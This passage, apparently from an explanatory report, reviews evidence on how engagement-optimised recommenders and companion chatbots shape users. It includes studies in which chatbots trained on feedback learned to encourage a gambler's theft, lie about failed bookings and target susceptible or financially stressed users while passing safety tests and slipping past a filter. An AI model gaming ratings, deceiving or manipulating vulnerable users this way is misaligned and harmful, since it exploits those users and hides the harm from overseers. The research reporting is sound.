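After three months, the chronological feed had made no detectable difference to how polarised people were, how much they knew about the election or whether they took part in politics. Related experiments from the same project had similar results. In one, researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users for three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023). In another, they cut content from like-minded sources by about a third and found no effect on any of eight measures of attitude. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effects from removing political adverts for six weeks.

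Liu and colleagues also found very little effect. Their viewers watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each next video from four recommendations. In the one-sided version, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched, and in the balanced version two did. The researchers measured policy attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1, and their first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04.

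Most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. In one of the minimum-wage experiments, one-sided recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by assigning some people a sequence of videos that grew steadily more extreme. Overall, the reported shifts in attitude were minimal.

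The two experiments on X did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to flag posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. For one group, the browser extension moved these posts far down the feed, cutting exposure to them by 91%. For another, it added more of them, raising exposure by 23%. A day after the experiment ended, participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees.

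People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of growth in American partisan hostility. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-degree change runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice as large as the estimate.

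Gauthier and colleagues found that the effect of X's algorithm depended on whether people switched to it or away from it. About a quarter of their participants had been using the chronological feed before the study. Among these participants, seven weeks with the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching did not change their party loyalties or their feelings about the two parties.

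The other participants had already been using the algorithm. Switching it off changed their views by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. This group was three times as large as the first, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of a detectable effect.

### Why the results differ

Seven days of re-ranked posts on X affected people's feelings, while three months of a chronological feed on Facebook did not. The length of the treatment can't explain this difference by itself.

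The difference in what each experiment removed probably matters more. A chronological feed changes people's exposure to many kinds of posts at once. On Facebook it reduced uncivil posts but increased untrustworthy ones, so any effects on attitudes could have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed exposure only to posts they expected to polarise people.

The Facebook experiment also switched off the algorithm for people who had used it for years. Its null result could mean that the algorithm never affected their attitudes, or that it affected them long before the study and the change lasted. The models of drift allow for such a lasting change. Under Kalimeris and colleagues' equations, switching off the algorithm would not undo it. In Chee and colleagues' model, preferences are pulled back towards an inherent taste, but this could take longer than three months.

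On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed could have a lasting effect by changing which accounts people follow. At the end of the experiment, 11.7% of the people they moved to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Posts from these accounts would keep appearing even if a person later switched back to the chronological feed. The researchers worked out what each person's chronological feed would have contained after seven weeks, and found 60% more posts by conservative accounts in the feeds of people who had spent that time on the algorithmic feed.

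The researchers did not switch these people back to a chronological feed to see whether the effect lasted. They infer that it does because people in the other group kept following the same kinds of accounts after seven weeks without the algorithm. The inference could fail if people who choose a chronological feed, who were older and more educated on average, react differently to an algorithm. The result held after adjusting for such differences, but the adjustment can't cover unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

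Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some support, because leaving removes the followed accounts as well. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, from the 2020 election, deactivation lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the threshold set in advance.

Other people's feeds may also have weakened the Facebook experiment. Iyer notes that users with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends who had the algorithm, and those friends' feeds influenced what they shared. The choice of outcome also matters. X's algorithm did not change party loyalty or dislike of the other side, which are hard to shift, but it did change opinions about events in the news, which people had held for less time.

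The positive results are therefore better evidence than the null ones on whether a feed can change people at all. But the effects are small, and nobody has shown how long they last. In the re-ranking experiment, people reported less anger and sadness while they saw fewer hostile posts, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

### Did anyone's tastes change?

Liu and colleagues recorded every video that people chose, which comes close to measuring taste. Conservatives with one-sided recommendations chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives with balanced ones. The same comparison among liberals showed a 6-point increase. But the one-sided menus contained more videos from one side, so a person picking at random would also have shifted by about 12 points. The change in viewing is therefore no evidence of a change in taste. A final round in which everyone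 chose from the same balanced menu could have provided such evidence.

People did have their own preferences. In every group, liberals and conservatives picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than chance. One-sided recommendations held people's attention only when the videos suited their tastes. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video watched 7.3 minutes longer with one-sided recommendations. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video watched 4.9 minutes less with them. The researchers suggest that many of these "moderates" leaned liberal.

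Following an account is a stronger sign of taste than picking a video, because the person chooses to see more of its posts. The new follows on X could reflect a taste that grew with exposure, or equally, people discovering accounts they would always have liked.

Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's picks to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so more use did not mean that people were getting the political tweets they said they wanted. These results compare two measures of preference at one moment and don't show whether either had changed.

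A system that learned from surveys instead of clicks could still reinforce an existing leaning. When the researchers rebuilt each feed from the tweets people said they valued, it was less angry and less partisan. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a larger pool might contain civil tweets from opponents that people would welcome.

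The most direct evidence on tastes comes from laboratory experiments. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues showed people a predicted rating for a television programme or a joke before they rated it themselves. The researchers deliberately made some predictions too high or too low. People's own ratings moved towards the prediction, and the effect depended on how reliable they thought the system was. In two later experiments, the same group found that inflated recommendations also made people willing to pay more for songs.

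These experiments show two links of the loop: a wrong prediction changes the rating, and the changed rating would then reinforce the error in a system that learns from ratings. But people gave their answers soon after seeing the number. Somebody unsure how much she likes a song may treat four stars as a useful hint, yet be no keener on that kind of music the following week. The experiments show that a displayed score can change a judgement, but leave open whether repeated exposure builds a lasting taste.

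### The amplification paradox

Researchers who send automated accounts through YouTube have often found that following its recommendations leads to more extreme videos. Studies of real people's browsing find that recommendations are not the main route to such videos, and that viewers often arrive from other websites. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to show that people's own choices could explain why these findings differ.

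The simulated platform has 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. The two extreme topics have 75 videos each and appeal strongly to only a few people. The recommender offers each user twenty videos she hasn't seen, using collaborative filtering based on the ten users with the most similar viewing histories.

In the first simulation, users pick from the twenty videos at random, as an automated account might. The recommendations drift towards the extremes whatever users start with. For those who start with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rises from about 13% to about 17% in 20 steps. In the second simulation, users choose videos according to how much they value each one. Most of them pass over the extreme videos, so the system learns to recommend such videos less.

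Ribeiro and colleagues measure amplification by comparing what a person watches with what she would watch if she could choose freely from the whole catalogue. If bread would make up a quarter of the baker's viewing with free choice, but makes up half of it on the app, the app amplifies bread. By this standard, the recommender in the second simulation showed users extreme topics less often than they would have chosen them. The result depends on how niche a topic is, not on its politics, so it would apply equally to videos about Japanese carpentry.

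The simulation models amplification of viewing rather than preference amplification, because tastes in it never change. The researchers ran it with one set of parameters and offer it as a possible explanation, comparing it to an existence proof. It shows that a recommender can favour extreme videos without people watching many of them, but it can't test whether watching them would change people's tastes.

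Later evidence complicates the first half of the paradox. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) describes a study, co-written by Ribeiro, suggesting that someone who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would see less radical content than people usually do. Liu and colleagues also found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so the older findings may have been right at the time.

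### Without other posters, creators or an audience

A conversation with Theo lacks most of what surrounds a person on a social platform, and this changes how far the findings apply.

She can't decline Theo's replies as a viewer can decline a video. The simulated users had twenty options at each step, and their refusals limited extreme content. Theo usually sends one reply. She still has some control, since she can change the subject, complain or leave, but only after reading it. In this respect, the reply is like the opening video in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which the researchers assigned. Whether moderates started with a liberal or a conservative video affected their attitudes by two to three times the smallest amount the experiments could reliably detect, while the mix of recommendations afterwards hardly mattered. Exposure that people don't choose may therefore affect them more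 than slanted recommendations do, though attitudes to the minimum wage are very different from a taste for company.

When an algorithm rewards angry posts, creators who want an audience learn to write angrier ones, and eventually even chronological feeds fill up with them. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand users can't detect this, because creators go on writing for everybody else. Milli and colleagues warn that their comparison may therefore understate the algorithm's long-term effect.

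A companion company can change its chatbot's replies directly through training, without waiting for creators to respond. If it randomly gives some users a model tuned for engagement, those users get the changed replies at once. The trial therefore captures the effect of a change in supply, which feed experiments miss. It would still miss what happens when the company trains its next model on the behaviour of users whom the first one had changed.

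Experiments on private chatbot conversations also allow cleaner comparisons than experiments on feeds, because one person's chats don't normally appear in another's. A Facebook user with a chronological feed still has friends whose feeds are ranked by the algorithm. But some of the effects on X may depend on other people being there. A user who sees strangers attack the opposing party learns how her own side behaves, which she can't learn from a chatbot's opinion. A companion chatbot also won't expose her to a friend who disagrees with her or a stranger with an unfamiliar hobby, unless the company designs it to introduce new subjects.

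The app's memory is a closer counterpart to followed accounts. Suppose a version of Theo tuned for engagement starts a goodnight ritual, and the app stores it as part of Theo's relationship with the user. If the company later replaces the model with one trained differently, the new model will read the stored notes and may continue the ritual. An experimenter comparing the two models at that point might find no difference and wrongly conclude that the tuning had never mattered. Clearing the memory for half of the users would separate the effect of the stored notes from changes in the users themselves.

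## A simulated recommender and a simulated chatbot that gain by influencing users

In Facebook's equations, the recommender amplifies users' tastes even though it only corrects its predictions. A system trained to collect clicks or thumbs-up can also amplify them in another way. Some people, and some states of mind, produce more of both than others, so the system can score higher by moving people into those states or by finding people who are already in them.

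Two experiments test this idea with simulated users, and Micah Carroll worked on both. In the first, a recommender gains by changing its users' tastes. In the second, a chatbot gains by distinguishing users who reward harmful replies from those who don't.

### When changing a person pays

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. A system loses 100 points the first time it shows him a conspiracy video, but the video makes him a believer, and every one after that earns 100 points. The loss and the gain cancel out over two videos. Over three or more, the system scores higher by converting Bob than by leaving him alone.

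By their definition, a training goal creates an incentive to influence when every best-scoring strategy makes a person's preferences develop differently than if the system had done nothing. The definition covers good influence as well as bad, so a tutor that got a child interested in fractions would also count. It doesn't require anyone to intend the change.

Whether converting Bob is worthwhile depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead the training counts rewards. The paper proves a general version of this result for a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return from the second to the first. If the changed person yields a higher average score than the original person ever could, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to change them, because the loss from converting someone occurs once while the gain continues.

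### Tastes on a circle

In their 2022 recommender experiment, Carroll and colleagues represent each user's taste as a direction on a circle. The videos are spread evenly around the same circle. A video is worth 1 to a user if it matches her taste exactly, 0 if it lies at a right angle to it, and −1 if it lies opposite. Users start with tastes near 130°.

A user picks a type of video with probability proportional to its share of the list times e^(β × value). This is the softmax rule again, but here it describes the user's choice, and β sets how consistently she picks what she likes.

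Her taste then changes according to a rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. She expects tomorrow's list to resemble the most common items in today's, and she tends to adopt a taste that would make such a list more enjoyable. For example, if the app fills her list with bread, her taste tends to shift toward bread. Her present taste still carries 90% of the weight.

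Carroll and colleagues set up the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. They set β to 1 for users with tastes near 80° and 4 for users near 270°. With an evenly mixed list, the average value per pick is then about 0.45 at 80° and 0.86 at 270°, because users near 270° rarely pick something they don't care for. The recommender therefore gains by moving users to 270°, where they are more predictable, even though they started 140 degrees away. Carroll and colleagues note that not every real setting will reward manipulation like this.

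### What each recommender did to its users

The researchers trained one recommender to optimize for only the user's next pick and another to optimize for nearly all her later picks too. They scored each user's picks separately against her taste at the time, her initial taste, and the taste she would have developed if a recommender had shown her items at random.

| Recommender | By current taste | By starting taste | By taste after random lists | Total |
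|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by driving users towards 270°. Judged by their starting tastes, the videos users picked were worth about nothing, no better than videos drawn at random from the whole circle. An engagement dashboard would show only the first column, so the long-horizon recommender would look like the best of the four.

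The short-sighted recommender shifted people's preferences in the same direction, though much less. Its objective did not reward changing them, but its lists still affected what people came to like.

For the last two rows, the researchers trained the recommenders on the sum of all three scores, which penalises moving people away from the two comparison tastes. The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, to slightly below that of the ordinary short-sighted one, but users' picks scored far higher when judged by their original tastes. As expected, the penalised recommenders have the highest totals, since they were trained to raise the total. Of the two, the long-horizon one had the higher total, which suggests that planning ahead helped to protect people's earlier tastes once the score counted them.

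### Forecasting a shift before launch

A real company can see users' clicks but not their tastes, so it can't fill in the second and third columns directly. Carroll and colleagues propose estimating them from old logs. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten picks each. The network takes the lists and picks so far and outputs an estimate of the user's current taste. Training adjusts the network until its estimates predict the next pick well.

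The researchers forecast the effect of a new recommender by letting it choose a list, simulating the user's pick, adding both to the history, and repeating. A second version infers the user's starting taste from her later picks, then replays her history with a different recommender.

The network estimated the next taste almost as accurately as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules. But its estimates depend on an assumption about how tastes determine picks. Without one, the same log could fit either a changed taste or an unchanged one, as with the keen bakers whose viewing rose from 40 minutes to 50.

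The network overrated the most manipulative recommender. It valued the long-horizon recommender's picks at 2.05, judged by the taste users would have had after random lists, but the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised version above the unpenalised one. A penalised recommender trained entirely on the network's simulated users also did well with the "real" ones, scoring a total of 15.52. Actual people will follow more complicated rules than these users did, so a company would need more varied data. It would also have no true figures to check its forecasts against.

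### Which changes count as safe

The penalty depends on what the designers compare people with, and neither of the two comparisons is neutral.

If a system is judged by the preferences its user started with, every change in those preferences counts as a loss. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy what its user, Charlie, wanted at the start. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

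Random lists allow people's tastes to change. According to the 2022 paper, the ideal comparison would be how tastes develop in someone who could see and weigh everything on offer, and random lists are a practical substitute. But random lists also influence tastes. In the simulation, they drew people towards 80°, the other place where people chose more consistently. On a real platform, they would expose people to whatever creators upload most, which might be football, adverts or angry posts.

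A comparison for Theo is even harder to find. A chatbot that sent random sentences would be useless as a baseline. A company could compare Theo's users with people who talk to the model as it was before it was tuned for engagement, people who have no chatbot, or people who spend the same hour with friends. The same lonely user might look harmed under one of these comparisons and helped under another.

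The 2024 paper examines eight possible training goals, including versions of these, and finds problems with all of them. Some reward influence that people would object to. Others are so restrictive that they often leave the system unable to do anything. The most restrictive goal permits influence only if every version of the person, before and after the change, would prefer the result to having no system. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition, because he wants opposite things as a sceptic and as a believer.

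### A chatbot trained on simulated thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the question in chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT's April 2025 update.

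In the setting called therapy-talk, each simulated user has a written profile with a job, a history and character traits. The user sends a message about a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence, and the chatbot replies once. Another copy of Llama then plays the user and rates the reply from 1 to 10.

Each round of training used 160 conversations per environment. The researchers treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the top group and less likely to give replies like those in the bottom group. The updated chatbot then held the next round of conversations.

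The researchers first assumed that every user would reward encouragement of the problem behaviour. Before training, the model almost always replied sensibly in therapy-talk, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. When one simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of stealing medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets, the trained chatbot called the plan clever.

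In other settings, the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view it could detect, including extreme ones. Similar training also made three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, more harmful.

### When two users in a hundred are susceptible

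Few people with a gambling problem would thank a therapist for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues next made only a minority of the simulated users reward such encouragement. The profiles of this minority described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles described independent people.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while replying appropriately to almost everyone else. The researchers gave one trained model two user profiles that differed only in character traits. It encouraged harmful behaviour in the gullible user and gave the independent one reasonable advice.

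A chatbot that can tell its users apart gets approval from the 98% for good advice and from the 2% for bad advice. If it had to treat everyone alike, the majority would outweigh the minority, because encouragement would lose far more approval than it gained.

This also makes the harm hard to find. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model. Nothing in the tests identified the person asking as susceptible. An average satisfaction score would not reveal the harm either, because the targeted users are satisfied.

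### Safety data and filters

As one of two remedies, the researchers mixed ordinary safety training into every round. In therapy-talk, this did little to reduce the harmful replies, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The other remedy was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and filter the harmful ones out of the training data, whatever rating the user had given. This often reduced the harm, but no version tested worked best in every setting. In therapy-talk, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline cases that remained.

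In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings. The chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This is arguably harder to detect, since people discover a false confirmation when they get to the airport but may never realize that the chatbot was discouraging them.

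### Newer models and other training methods

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) ran the closest follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They adapted three of the settings, made half of the users susceptible, and trained eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study extends the result to more models but not to current ones.

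In therapy-talk, larger models exploited susceptible users less. The rank correlation between model size and exploitation was −0.84, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. In the other two settings, larger models exploited these users more, with correlations of 0.81 for advice about risky behaviour and 0.72 for political questions.

Two features of the settings explain most of the reversal. In therapy-talk, the chatbot is instructed to act as a therapist and has notes that explicitly identify the user as vulnerable. In the advice setting, it is a friendly assistant and can infer the user's vulnerability only from their approval-seeking tone. When Eshuijs and colleagues added the therapist role and explicit notes to the advice setting and removed the differences in tone, the results came close to those of therapy-talk. Larger models seem better both at heeding explicit warnings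 and at noticing and using hints. Theo is a friend rather than a therapist, and nobody labels his users as vulnerable, so the advice setting is probably the better guide to companions.

The training method matters too. Williams and colleagues picked the highest- and lowest-rated conversations from a large batch, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if its rating was high enough. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which mostly reinforces what a model already tends to write, so earlier safety training protected their models more. Two 7-billion-parameter models without that training became about as exploitative in therapy-talk as the smallest chat models.

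High ratings didn't require harm. In therapy-talk and in the advice setting, replies that included a question for the user tended to get higher ratings. In therapy-talk, the larger models generally reached high ratings with much less harmful encouragement than the smaller ones.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Google, without training them on feedback. They gave each model a hidden sales goal, such as getting an airline customer to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. The customer's message included either a sentence such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or a matching sentence stating the opposite.

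Twelve of the fifteen models used a customer's distress or money trouble to push the goal. In the nine open models, admitting to money trouble raised the share of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more than the opposite statement did. In the newest Gemini model, the difference was 21.6 points. Two newer GPT models did not target these customers, and one of them, GPT-5.4-mini, was less likely to exploit customers who admitted to money trouble than those who said the opposite. Developers can evidently prevent this behaviour, at least when the goal comes from an instruction, but these results don't show whether the prevention would last through months of training on user ratings.

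In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. On a simulated social network, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. This supports the idea that training for approval can reward harmful methods, but the models were appealing to whole audiences rather than targeting a few users. None of these three studies repeats the test in which 2% of users are susceptible on a current frontier model.

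### What a conversation gives away

A recommender could also target a susceptible minority, but it would usually have to identify them from clicks, which provide less information than sentences do.

Suppose a system gains one point by encouraging a gambler who is susceptible and loses one point by encouraging anyone else. Encouragement raises its expected score only if it is more than 50% sure that the user is susceptible, and it starts out 2% sure. If susceptible people are twice as likely as others to watch a casino clip, the system needs to see the user watch about six such clips, even if each one counts as fresh evidence. Now suppose a user writes, as the pharmacist did, that she just needs someone to tell her it's okay. If susceptible people are fifty times as likely as others to write this, one message raises the system's estimate from 2% to just over 50%.

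These numbers are invented, and a busy feed can log six clips in a few minutes. But repeated clicks often carry the same information, and casino clips attract people who find casinos funny as well as people in debt. A chatbot can also ask questions, as when Theo asks how the review went. The question is friendly, and the answer may show how badly his user needs reassurance.

Williams and colleagues tested how much information the chatbot needed to distinguish susceptible users from others. They removed the profiles and made the two groups' opening messages identical, so the chatbot could tell the groups apart only from the rest of the conversation. The trained chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. In another version, where the opening messages differed subtly, it had difficulty distinguishing the groups after one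 message but did so easily after two.

The chatbot can learn whom to target even from a clue unrelated to vulnerability. When the profiles differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called them gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have prompted the safety-trained model to take extra care. A companion app stores hundreds of such details, any of which might correlate with a tendency to reward bad replies.

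In these follow-up tests, though, half of the users were susceptible. If only 20 of an app's 1,000 users were susceptible, a chatbot with the same error rates would send harmful replies to 15 of those 20 and to 196 of the other 980. Most of those 196 would object, and further training would make the chatbot more cautious. The experiments therefore show that a chatbot can find a 2% minority from a revealing profile and a large group from conversation alone, but not that it can find a 2% minority from conversation alone.

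The result was less clear for loneliness, the disclosure most relevant to companions. Jiang and colleagues found that customers who said they had nobody to talk to were no more likely to be exploited than customers who said they had family and friends. But when a reply did exploit the remark, the most common tactic was to present the chatbot as someone the customer could rely on.

### Why short-sighted training does not remove the problem

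If long-horizon training creates the incentive to convert Bob, rewarding each reply separately and ignoring what happens afterwards could remove it, but a chatbot trained this way can still learn to target susceptible users. The therapy-talk chatbot did so even though it replied to each user only once and received a single rating. It didn't need to change these users first, because they would already rate a harmful reply highly.

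The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues separates three effects of a shorter horizon. A shorter horizon rules out influence that takes many steps to carry out. It also removes the incentive to influence users if the reward comes late, as with Bob. But it prevents the system from accounting for later drawbacks too, such as those of clickbait. A recommender that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait because it earns a click now, while one that looks further ahead can learn that disappointed viewers stop clicking. YouTube began exploring longer horizons partly for this reason.

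Systems can also influence users without being rewarded for it. The short-sighted recommender, for example, still pushed users towards 270°, though by less. An early version of that work, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), argued against relying on short-sighted systems because they too can shift preferences in unwanted ways.

Scoring each of Theo's replies separately would remove any reward for slowly making his user dependent on him. It would still reward him for telling her that her manager is a fool if she taps thumbs-up, and the score would not reflect a later falling-out with her manager. Scoring over a longer period would penalize the reply only if the quarrel made her use the app less, and would reward it if the quarrel made her turn to Theo more.

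Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and the chatbots became no more harmful than with one or two steps. They think weak training methods explain this, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve. So far, the recommender simulation provides evidence about long horizons that the chatbot experiment does not.

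### Are the two experiments about the same thing?

Users' preferences change only in the recommender experiment. A simulated viewer whose taste moves from 130° to near 270° chooses differently from then on. Each therapy-talk user sends one message and doesn't return, so the pharmacist never becomes keener on lottery tickets or on hearing that her plans are clever.

Williams and colleagues call the chatbot's behaviour "feedback gaming" because it exploits a flaw in how users already give ratings. They keep "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to what a person values.

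The chatbot experiment demonstrates the first link of the feedback loop, since a real language model adapted to the ratings it received. It does not test the second link, whether exposure changes the person. The recommender experiment includes all three links, but the researchers wrote the rule for the second one themselves. It therefore shows what a recommender would do if people adapted their tastes to their feeds, but it is not evidence that people do so.

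The simulated ratings are a further weakness, because a language model playing a gambler may reward encouragement more reliably than a real gambler would. Williams and colleagues considered a trial with real users too costly and possibly unethical. They point to another study, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct. This suggests that people's ratings can be exploited too, at least in low-stakes tasks.

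A milder experiment could test whether training a chatbot on people's ratings changes their preferences as well as learning them. Researchers could train a chatbot on volunteers' ratings of small talk for a month, and have the volunteers rate the same set of replies at the start and at the end. If they rated flattery higher the second time than a comparison group did, the training would have changed what they liked.

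## How Chai and Meta trained companion chatbots for engagement

Researchers wrote the simulated gamblers in the last section to reward bad advice, whereas companion companies collect reactions from real customers. Two of these companies, Chai Research and Meta, have published accounts of how they train chatbots on those reactions and how much people then use the chatbots.

Chai trained its chatbots for engagement before Meta did. Its app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that made conversations up to 70% longer and raised 30-day retention by more than 30%. These are relative changes, so if 10 in every 100 new users would have come back on day 30 without the method, about 13 would with it.

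### How Chai turned behaviour into labels

Chai started with GPT-J, a freely available language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels, because training it on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. Chai then left the chatbot unchanged and trained a separate, much smaller reward model on data from users.

The researchers took labels from the logs because paying people to judge millions of replies would have been slow. The continuation label marked a reply as good if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it. When that number was two, the last two replies of every conversation were marked as bad. The retry label marked a reply as bad if the user pressed the button for a different one. The app also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars.

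Chai Research got far more data from how users behaved than from the ratings they gave. It reported in a blog post about the method that its chatbots sent 70 million replies a day. Users retried about 20% of them, rewrote 3% and gave star ratings to 1%.

For each message, the chatbot generated four replies and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. This method is the simpler of the two that Shapira and colleagues analyse.

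The researchers trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million labelled replies. Each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and the gain had not levelled off at the largest size. Drafting 16 replies instead of four for the reward model to choose from lengthened conversations by roughly another 14%, but it used more computing power and took longer, and every extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%.

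### Longer conversations and returning users

Conversation length and retention turned out to be different targets. In a 30-day A/B test, Irvine and colleagues assigned new users to chatbots that used one of three reward models or none.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
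| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The continuation label lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. Each retention estimate has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the order of the top two labels is uncertain. Still, a reply that keeps a user typing evidently doesn't always bring them back the next month. If a chatbot ended every message with a teasing question, a user might answer them all and still tire of it within days.

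A retry is closer to a complaint than to a sign of absorption, so much of the gain in retention may have come from sending fewer replies that people disliked. The star-rating results support this interpretation. Reward models trained to avoid the worst-rated replies lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%, while one trained to aim for four stars made no detectable difference. Users already gave four stars in 84% of ratings, which left little room for improvement. These results are consistent with the system getting better at serving tastes its users already had.

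The advantage in retention grew over the month, which could reflect either a growing taste for the tuned chatbot or a small, steady advantage that compounded. If the tuned chatbot made each user 0.9% more likely to stay from one day to the next, the difference would compound to about 30% in 30 days without anybody's taste changing.

The measure of length also leaves out the users whose taste seems most likely to grow. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, but one in a thousand had more than 5,000. These very long conversations made the average unstable, so the researchers averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. A user whose chats with Theo grew from 90 messages to 300 would have dropped out of the average.

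### What Chai has published since

Chai's users can rewrite a chatbot's reply, which shows the company what they wanted it to say. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues trained models on these edits in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (2023). They scored safety with a classifier that estimates how likely each reply is to be harmless, and compared the models' user retention with that of an early model trained only on fiction.

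| Model | Safety score | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Early model | 50.5% | – |
| Trained on all edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| Trained on safe edits only | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Trained on all edits, with a filter on unsafe text | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Copying everything users wrote made the chatbot less safe, and the version with a filter retained the most users. Users' edits may therefore be an imperfect guide to what brings them back. But the paper gives no margins of error, so the ranking could be partly due to chance.

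*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) followed, describing the company's moderation, audits and safety training. In *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), Lu, Liu and colleagues had one of three modestly sized models, chosen at random, write each reply. Over 30 days on the app, the mixture had higher engagement and retention than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model several times larger than the three combined.

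More recent information comes from the company's own pages, which are much less detailed. Chai Research's *Applied Research* says that monetisation and engagement metrics rise when the AI improves, and lists recommender systems among the company's techniques. *AI Post Training* announces reinforcement learning with ten times the previous computing power on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and describes the improvement as continuous. Chai has gone from choosing among a small model's drafts to changing the weights of a very large one, but it has published no experiment on the newer system as detailed as the one from 2023.

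### How Meta's training cycle works

Meta has disclosed more. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed V1 to V7 before the public launch in July 2024 and released V8 to V15 by the following spring. All build on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Meta's general-purpose language model.

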